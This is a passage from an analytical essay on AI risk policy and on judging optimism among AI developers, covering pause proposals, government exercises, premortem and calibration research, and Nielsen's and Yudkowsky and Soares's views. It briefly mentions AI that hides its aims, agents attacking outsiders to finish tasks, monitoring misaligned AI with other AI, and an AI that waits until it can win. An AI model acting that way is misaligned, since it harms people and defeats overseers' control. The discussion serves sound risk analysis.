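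The story also raises a concern about withholding finished models from the public, which seemed to have little downside when the worry was China's progress. If a company keeps using those models itself, the gap between its capabilities and everyone else's grows with every month of delay. A cap on the capabilities of all models, including unreleased ones, doesn't have this effect, though Barak notes that a pause could protect the leading companies from newcomers, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the countries that already had the bomb. He also mentions a pause plan from the AI Futures Project that calls for fully open research and wide access to AI, so slowing down doesn't have to concentrate power.

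Barak wants narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. This is sensible for biological weapons, where DNA synthesis companies can screen orders. It is harder with an AI that hides its aims, because the risk may not be measurable until late. Barak expects to see warning signs before then, since current models mostly fail through clumsy attempts at the task they were given rather than secret plans. His employer sells AI to a very large number of people and would lose from broad restrictions. In a later post, he argued for using monitored AI to keep misaligned AI in check, but Mowshowitz observes in *Being Against Handoverism* that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know a good way to set.

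### Government exercises

Governments have worked through AI scenarios themselves. Before the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, the British Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030, including one in which highly capable AI behaves unpredictably and another in which AI disappoints and investors lose interest. The office intended officials to test policies against all five. That same week, the government announced its AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models. The scenarios may have strengthened the case for the institute, but they can't have been the original reason for it, because it grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up months earlier.

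In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry to practise responding to an attack on an AI system. It held a second exercise that September, and in January 2025 it published a playbook, based partly on the two exercises, for sharing information about such attacks. Participants learned whom they would need to call in an attack. That is an improvement, but the playbook is voluntary, and neither exercise involved officials giving up any benefit of AI in return for safety.

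Governments could test whether a scenario exercise changes decisions by copying the transport workshop in which Phadnis and his colleagues recorded people's choices before anyone saw the scenarios. Ministers might first write down, for example, how long a company should wait before using a new model to build the next one. After the exercise, they would answer again and explain any change.

### Who should do the weighing

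AI companies currently do most of this weighing, and they have the best evidence. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company kept most of the evidence METR had found most informative out of the published report, to avoid helping competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and retains its overall conclusions, but a legislator who reads it can't check the reasoning behind them.

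Companies can gain from slowing down together as well as from going ahead. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) notes that OpenAI called for limits when its revenue had reportedly stalled at about $50 billion a year, while four of its contracts for computing power were worth about $710 billion. A company that slows down alone loses customers, but it may keep them if its rivals slow down too. Four subscribers have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over the September agreement to slow down, claiming that it would restrict improvements to products they pay for. The companies' safety arguments may still be sincere, since OpenAI and Anthropic have also accepted delays on their own, but their financial interests make them poor judges of how much delay is right.

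Amodei proposes a law with independent audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a regulator that can block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz supports these ideas but doubts they would have much force. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he complains that a company could satisfy a reporting law with one document and make its real decisions with another. Auditors who can see internal decisions would make this harder.

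Even an honest auditor can only estimate the risk. How much benefit to give up to reduce it depends on people's values, and their interests differ. A launch can benefit old people at much higher levels of risk than it can benefit children, and the poor have more reason than the rich to accept risk for the sake of growth, if they share in it. Future people can't vote, and counting even a limited number of them nearly doubled Jones's figure for safety spending. Altman is right that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, but he doesn't say how it should decide.

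Evaluators with full access could estimate how much each measure changes the risk, and elected legislators could decide whether that change is worth the delay. The legislators should see the harms and benefits separately for the old, the young and the poor, because an average can hide the fact that a policy helps one group and harms another. They could also use surveys of how many years of delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk.

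That still leaves out most of the people affected. About 96% of the world's population lives outside the United States and has no vote on what American companies build. Other governments, and the European Union, can keep a model out of their markets, but this gives them little protection from a model that its developer never releases.

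## How to judge optimism formed after examining the downside

People outside AI companies can rarely see what happens inside them, yet they often have to decide how far to trust developers who have studied the dangers and still expect AI to go well. These developers should know more than people who have never thought about the subject, but studying the dangers may only have made them better at defending a view they already held.

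### Wise and foolish optimism

Nielsen faced this problem himself. He believes research will probably uncover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods that would let a small group do catastrophic damage, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. This made him deeply pessimistic for some time. Then he began to ask whether someone could believe all this and still be optimistic.

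He decided that optimism is wise when people acknowledge the risk and then work on it. Optimism that depends on denying a real risk is foolish, like that of a cancer patient who resolves to be cheerful and carries on as though nothing were wrong. The distinction is as much about how people act as about what they expect. A wise optimist could put the chance of disaster at 40%, and someone who denied the danger could turn out to be right.

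Nielsen sees reason for hope in how often people have made dangerous technologies safe. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet airliner. In his account, three crashed in the first year, sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build much safer jets. He calls this a *safety loop*. It works well when the harm is quick and visible and falls on the customer, because companies then lose money by selling dangerous products.

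Fixing a technology's harms after they appear works badly when the harm is slow or falls on someone else. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. These removed the danger in the kitchen but damaged the ozone layer. Scientists took decades to understand the damage, and governments had to agree on treaties to stop it.

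Nielsen expects companies to make AI that follows instructions and behaves politely, because customers want that. But this kind of safety also makes AI more attractive to buy, which speeds up the development of more powerful systems. His optimism therefore depends on people supplying enough *non-market safety*, meaning protection that companies have no short-term commercial interest in providing, and he thinks there is far too little of it.

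The history Nielsen relies on is more reassuring about some dangers than others. Manufacturers could learn from the Comet airliner crashes because they killed only a small fraction of the world's passengers, but nobody could learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone. The ozone treaties are a better precedent, since governments acted before the worst happened, but they had measurements of the damage as evidence. Nielsen accepts that people find it much harder to agree about the threat from superintelligence.

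### Imagining that a plan has failed

No study has tracked AI optimists to see whether those who had examined the dangers judged better. The closest evidence comes from ordinary plans. In a *premortem*, a technique the psychologist Gary Klein popularized, a team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down the reasons.

Collins, in *The premortem*, finds that research on the technique is limited. Klein's best-known article cites one experiment, published by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington in 1989. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened came up with about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Klein described this as a 30% improvement in identifying reasons *correctly*, but the researchers never assessed whether the reasons were any good.

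In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. The students then wrote down solutions, and confidence recovered most among those who had imagined failure. This looks rather like optimism after examination, since these students became more confident after finding remedies for the failures they had imagined. But nobody carried out the plan, so we can't tell whether either change in confidence was justified.

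In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach. Students who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. The researchers measured the students' confidence and how well they felt they understood the plan, but not whether their judgement had improved.

An experiment by Gallop and Bischoff in 2016, which Collins also describes, came closer to measuring accuracy. Teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The case came from a real project, so an expert panel could check which teams had foreseen the serious problems that had surprised the original planners. Teams that used a premortem did better than teams that brainstormed. The technique can evidently help people find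 real dangers, though this doesn't mean they can judge how likely those dangers are.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results or set themselves goals. Imagining failure made them less overconfident, especially compared with imagining success. But they tended to blame the imagined failure on bad luck or other things outside their control, and they did no more than anyone else to improve their results. An AI company could easily do the same by working through catastrophes that are the fault of terrorists or a Chinese rival. Its staff would become more worried about AI but remain just as confident in themselves.

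### Whether forecasts get better

*Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) compared sales forecasts with actual sales at 6,594 American businesses, most of them small, over five years. Owners forecast their sales for the next three months and could win money by coming within 10% of the true figure. Only 18% of forecasts came that close, and the average forecast was about 16% too high. When the researchers asked owners in one round how likely they were to win, the average answer was 63%.

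The researchers then asked some owners, chosen at random, to list a range of outcomes from lowest to highest, with a probability for each, before making their forecast. The others did this afterwards. Across 2,480 responses, considering the extremes first made no measurable difference to optimism or accuracy. The exercise was very brief, and someone who studies AI catastrophe for a year might gain more. Having owners look up their own recent sales raised the share of accurate forecasts by two percentage points, about as much as they would have gained by repeating the last quarter's figure.

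A person is *well calibrated* if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) contrasts American weather forecasters, who come very close to this, with nine doctors who made more than 1,500 judgements about pneumonia. When the doctors were 80% sure, they were right about 20% of the time. The forecasters learn within hours whether they were right, while the doctors often had to wait much longer. People who predict an AI catastrophe get no such feedback until it is too late to be useful.

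In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) found that even giving people a score after every answer did not improve their calibration. People inclined to actively open-minded thinking, which includes looking for reasons they might be wrong, were better calibrated overall. The Behavioural Insights Team cites a study in which training helped overconfident intelligence analysts but made underconfident ones even less confident on some tasks.

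### Effort and stubbornness

Thinking about obstacles may help people reach a goal even if it doesn't improve their predictions. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen developed *mental contrasting*, in which people picture a wish coming true and then picture what stands in the way. Her research suggests that picturing only the happy outcome reduces effort. After mental contrasting, people who expect to succeed commit more firmly to the goal, while those who doubt they will succeed tend to postpone or drop it.

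Wang, Wang and Gai (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*, combined 24 samples totalling 15,907 people. Participants used mental contrasting together with plans of the form "if this obstacle arises, I will do that", for goals such as exercising more or studying for an exam. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, or 0.24 after a correction for missing unfavourable studies. At 0.24, the typical person who used the technique did better than about 60% of those who didn't. The two largest samples, both of students on online courses, together made up 87% of participants and had effects below 0.1.

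This modestly supports Nielsen's belief that optimists who face the difficulties get more done. But the studies measured whether people achieved their goals, not whether their expectations were accurate. The goals were also personal. A student can pass an exam by working harder, but a safety researcher can't make a rival company careful that way.

Optimists who have faced the counterarguments may also hold their views more firmly. In the early 1960s the psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis chose beliefs that people had rarely heard questioned, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. Some students studied arguments for the belief, while others read a few arguments against it, along with refutations. When both groups later read a strong attack on the belief, the students who had seen counterarguments held on to it much better, even when the attack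 used arguments that were new to them. McGuire compared this to vaccination and called it *inoculation*.

The outcome there was persistence of belief, and inoculation can protect a false belief as well as a true one. A researcher who has heard every argument for catastrophe may remain hopeful because the arguments are bad, or because the researcher has become practised at answering them. The same is true of a pessimist who has a reply to every hopeful story.

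### Four questions for an optimist

Neither confidence nor firmness shows that an optimist is right, so an outsider needs to look at what the optimist will commit to.

*Does the optimist state a probability?* "I'm hopeful" is compatible with a 10% chance of catastrophe and with a 0.1% chance, which can call for different policies. Outsiders can also check an optimist's smaller forecasts, for example about whether a company will keep a safety promise. Suppose two optimists each make 20 such forecasts, and 16 of each person's come true. One had given every forecast 80% and the other had given every forecast 95%. A standard measure, the Brier score, averages the squared errors, so lower is better:

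first optimist: (16 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) ÷ 20 = 0.16
second optimist: (16 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.95²) ÷ 20 ≈ 0.18.

They were right equally often, but only the first accurately predicted how often that would be. This is weak evidence about their views on extinction, since good short-term forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament disagreed about the long-term risk.

*Does the optimist name the conditions of success?* An optimist might expect AI to go well as long as governments can inspect the laboratories. Others then know what to watch for, and the optimist should become less hopeful if the inspections never happen.

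*What would change the optimist's mind?* The answer is worth much more before an event than after it, when people can explain almost anything.

Optimists should hold AI's benefits and dangers to the same standard of evidence. If they want a demonstrated pathway for every disaster, they should also want one for the cures they expect from AI. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) proposed that explaining any plausible alternative outcome, not only the opposite one, would lead people to consider several possibilities and so reduce bias. An optimist could try this by explaining how AI might turn out to be disappointing, as well as how it might kill everyone.

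Pessimists should have to answer the same questions.

### One hopeful text and one grim one

In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the charge that they are gloomy. The page is useful to compare with Nielsen's essay.

| Question | Nielsen | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a probability? | Only a loose guess at when superintelligence will arrive | No figure, but clearly more than 50% for catastrophe |
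| Are there conditions for success? | Enough non-market safety, keeping pace with AI's power | A halt to AI development, then much more time |
| What would change the view? | Partly stated | Not stated |
| Do benefits and dangers face the same standard? | Yes, but a low one | Only if good outcomes are as narrow a target as the argument assumes |

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that they are more enthusiastic than most people about nuclear power and genetic engineering, and somewhat less worried about nuclear war. That is a good answer to the charge that they dislike technology in general, but it doesn't show that they are right about AI, just as Nielsen's years of worrying don't show that he is right to be hopeful.

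Yudkowsky and Soares also reject counting hopeful stories against frightening ones and settling in the middle. A writer could invent hundreds of stories in which, 200 years from now, there are exactly eight whales, all purple, but predicting that outcome would still be absurd because it is so specific. They think a good future for humans is a similarly narrow outcome for a superintelligence to produce, because developers have very little ability to choose where it will steer the world and most directions are bad for us.

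Yudkowsky and Soares are right about counting stories. Their comparison with purple whales is less convincing, because many people are trying to produce AI that treats humans well and nobody is trying to produce purple whales. They say that a narrow outcome needs powerful forces steering towards it. The dispute is therefore over how well developers can steer, and experiments can provide some evidence about that. Their answer would be stronger if they named a result that would reassure them, such as a training method that kept working in situations the system had never encountered.

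Nielsen does better on this question. He says he would favour a future in which superintelligence takes over much of human work and power if he were confident that its developers put non-market safety first. To be convinced, he would want to see a company make major sacrifices for that safety now, not promise them for later. In 2024 he wasn't optimistic that any leading company would do this. Outsiders can check whether a company meets this condition. Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next flagship model for about two months might count as a small sacrifice of the right kind. But a company could make large sacrifices and still lose control of its AI, so meeting Nielsen's condition should increase our trust in the company more than our confidence that its technology is safe.

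He holds his hopes and fears to the same low standard of evidence. He pictures an end to ageing and unnecessary illness, but acknowledges that he is imagining these possibilities, not predicting or justifying them. His belief in recipes for ruin also rests largely on intuition. He complains that people who want to slow AI down ask for a concrete path to safety, people who want to speed it up ask for a concrete path to doom, and neither side can supply what the other wants. The complaint is fair, but a reader who has to choose a policy has only his intuitions to go on, without an estimate for either outcome.

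Some decisions depend less than others on having a figure. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even fifty-fifty odds of extinction would more than justify a forceful international response, and a reader can agree without accepting their gloomier estimate. Nielsen's proposals also include work that would be worthwhile over a wide range of risks, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

### Learning from events and learning from scenarios

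People can lose their optimism because of something they imagined or something that happened. Carlsmith more than doubled his estimate of the risk, largely because he thought harder about what facing very capable machines would be like. Amodei based his call for a slower pace on events, including the attack on Hugging Face.

An attack of that kind is evidence, and its weight depends on how surprising it would have been if the optimist were right. Suppose an optimist thinks there is a 20% chance that current training methods tend to produce agents that will attack outsiders to finish a task. If they do, the optimist expects a 60% chance of a known attack within a year. If they don't, the chance is 10%. After an attack, the 20% should rise to

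(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 60%.

After a year without one, it should fall to 0.08 ÷ 0.80 = 10%.

Reading a scenario about such an attack provides neither observation, but it can lead the optimist to write down the 60% and the 10% in advance. This is a good reason to examine scenarios before anything has gone wrong. Someone who first thinks about runaway agents just after an attack has to decide what the attack means while frightened or looking for a way to explain it away.

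Amodei had thought about AI's dangers for years, so the Hugging Face attack probably gave him evidence of a risk he had already considered more than it showed him a new one. A reader who had never imagined that agents might attack anyone without instructions would have learned both that this was possible and that it had happened. That reader could reasonably change their mind more than Amodei did.

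Optimists who insist on waiting for incidents will learn a good deal about harms that occur on a small scale first, as air crashes do. But an AI that waited until it could win, like the one in *AI 2027*, would cause no earlier incidents for them to learn from. They should therefore say which dangers they expect to show up first in smaller incidents.

### Reasons to discount an optimist

Some people name the risks and then carry on as before. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, who were spending a year making video games. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 reasons why their project might fail and 16.7 ways of preventing it. Excessive complexity was among their main worries, yet surprisingly few teams simplified their designs. They may have had good reasons, but a long list of risks doesn't guarantee a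 changed plan. When an AI company publishes such a list, a reader can ask what it cancelled, delayed or redesigned as a result.

A financial interest can also sustain optimism. In the sales experiment, Bloom and colleagues offered randomly chosen owners up to $400 for an accurate forecast. At the highest reward, average optimism fell by about three-quarters, so owners could apparently set much of it aside when it might lose them money. But each extra $100 raised the share of accurate forecasts by only 0.9 percentage points, because most of the error did not come from average overoptimism. Correcting for a developer's financial interest may likewise make a forecast less optimistic without making it much more reliable.

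Nielsen admits he was tempted to decide that superintelligence will supply its own safety, because he could then have returned to AI work that he enjoyed and that paid well. He half convinced himself while writing, but in the end he chose work with less money and status. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. Such choices are good evidence of sincerity, but people can make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Pessimists also have financial incentives, such as selling books and raising money for organisations.

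Habit is harder to detect, because someone who works with a frightening possibility every day may grow calmer either from getting used to it, though the danger is the same, or from learning something reassuring. Nielsen's teachers warned him about nuclear war, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer, and he later noticed that many of the disasters they predicted had not happened. That is some reason for calm, but people averted several of those disasters by acting on the warnings. To tell habit from learning, one can ask a specialist who has grown calmer what they have found out. Bostrom's recent emphasis on the harms of delay at least comes with models that his critics can examine.

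The people who still work in AI after studying its dangers are not a random sample of those who studied them. Suppose 100 researchers join a company and examine the main scenarios, after which 60 are hopeful and 40 are not. If 50 of the hopeful ones stay but only 10 of the others do, 50 of the remaining 60 (83%) are hopeful. A visitor might think that studying the subject makes nearly everyone optimistic, when only 60% of the original group were hopeful after doing so. A campaign group that recruited from those who left would give the opposite impression.

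Nielsen thinks companies select ideas as well as people, because safety work that helps a company grow will gain staff and influence there, and work that gets in the way will not. The selection isn't complete, since Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic despite his public warning. To measure this selection, researchers would have to ask people what they believe when they are hired and again years later, including those who have left.
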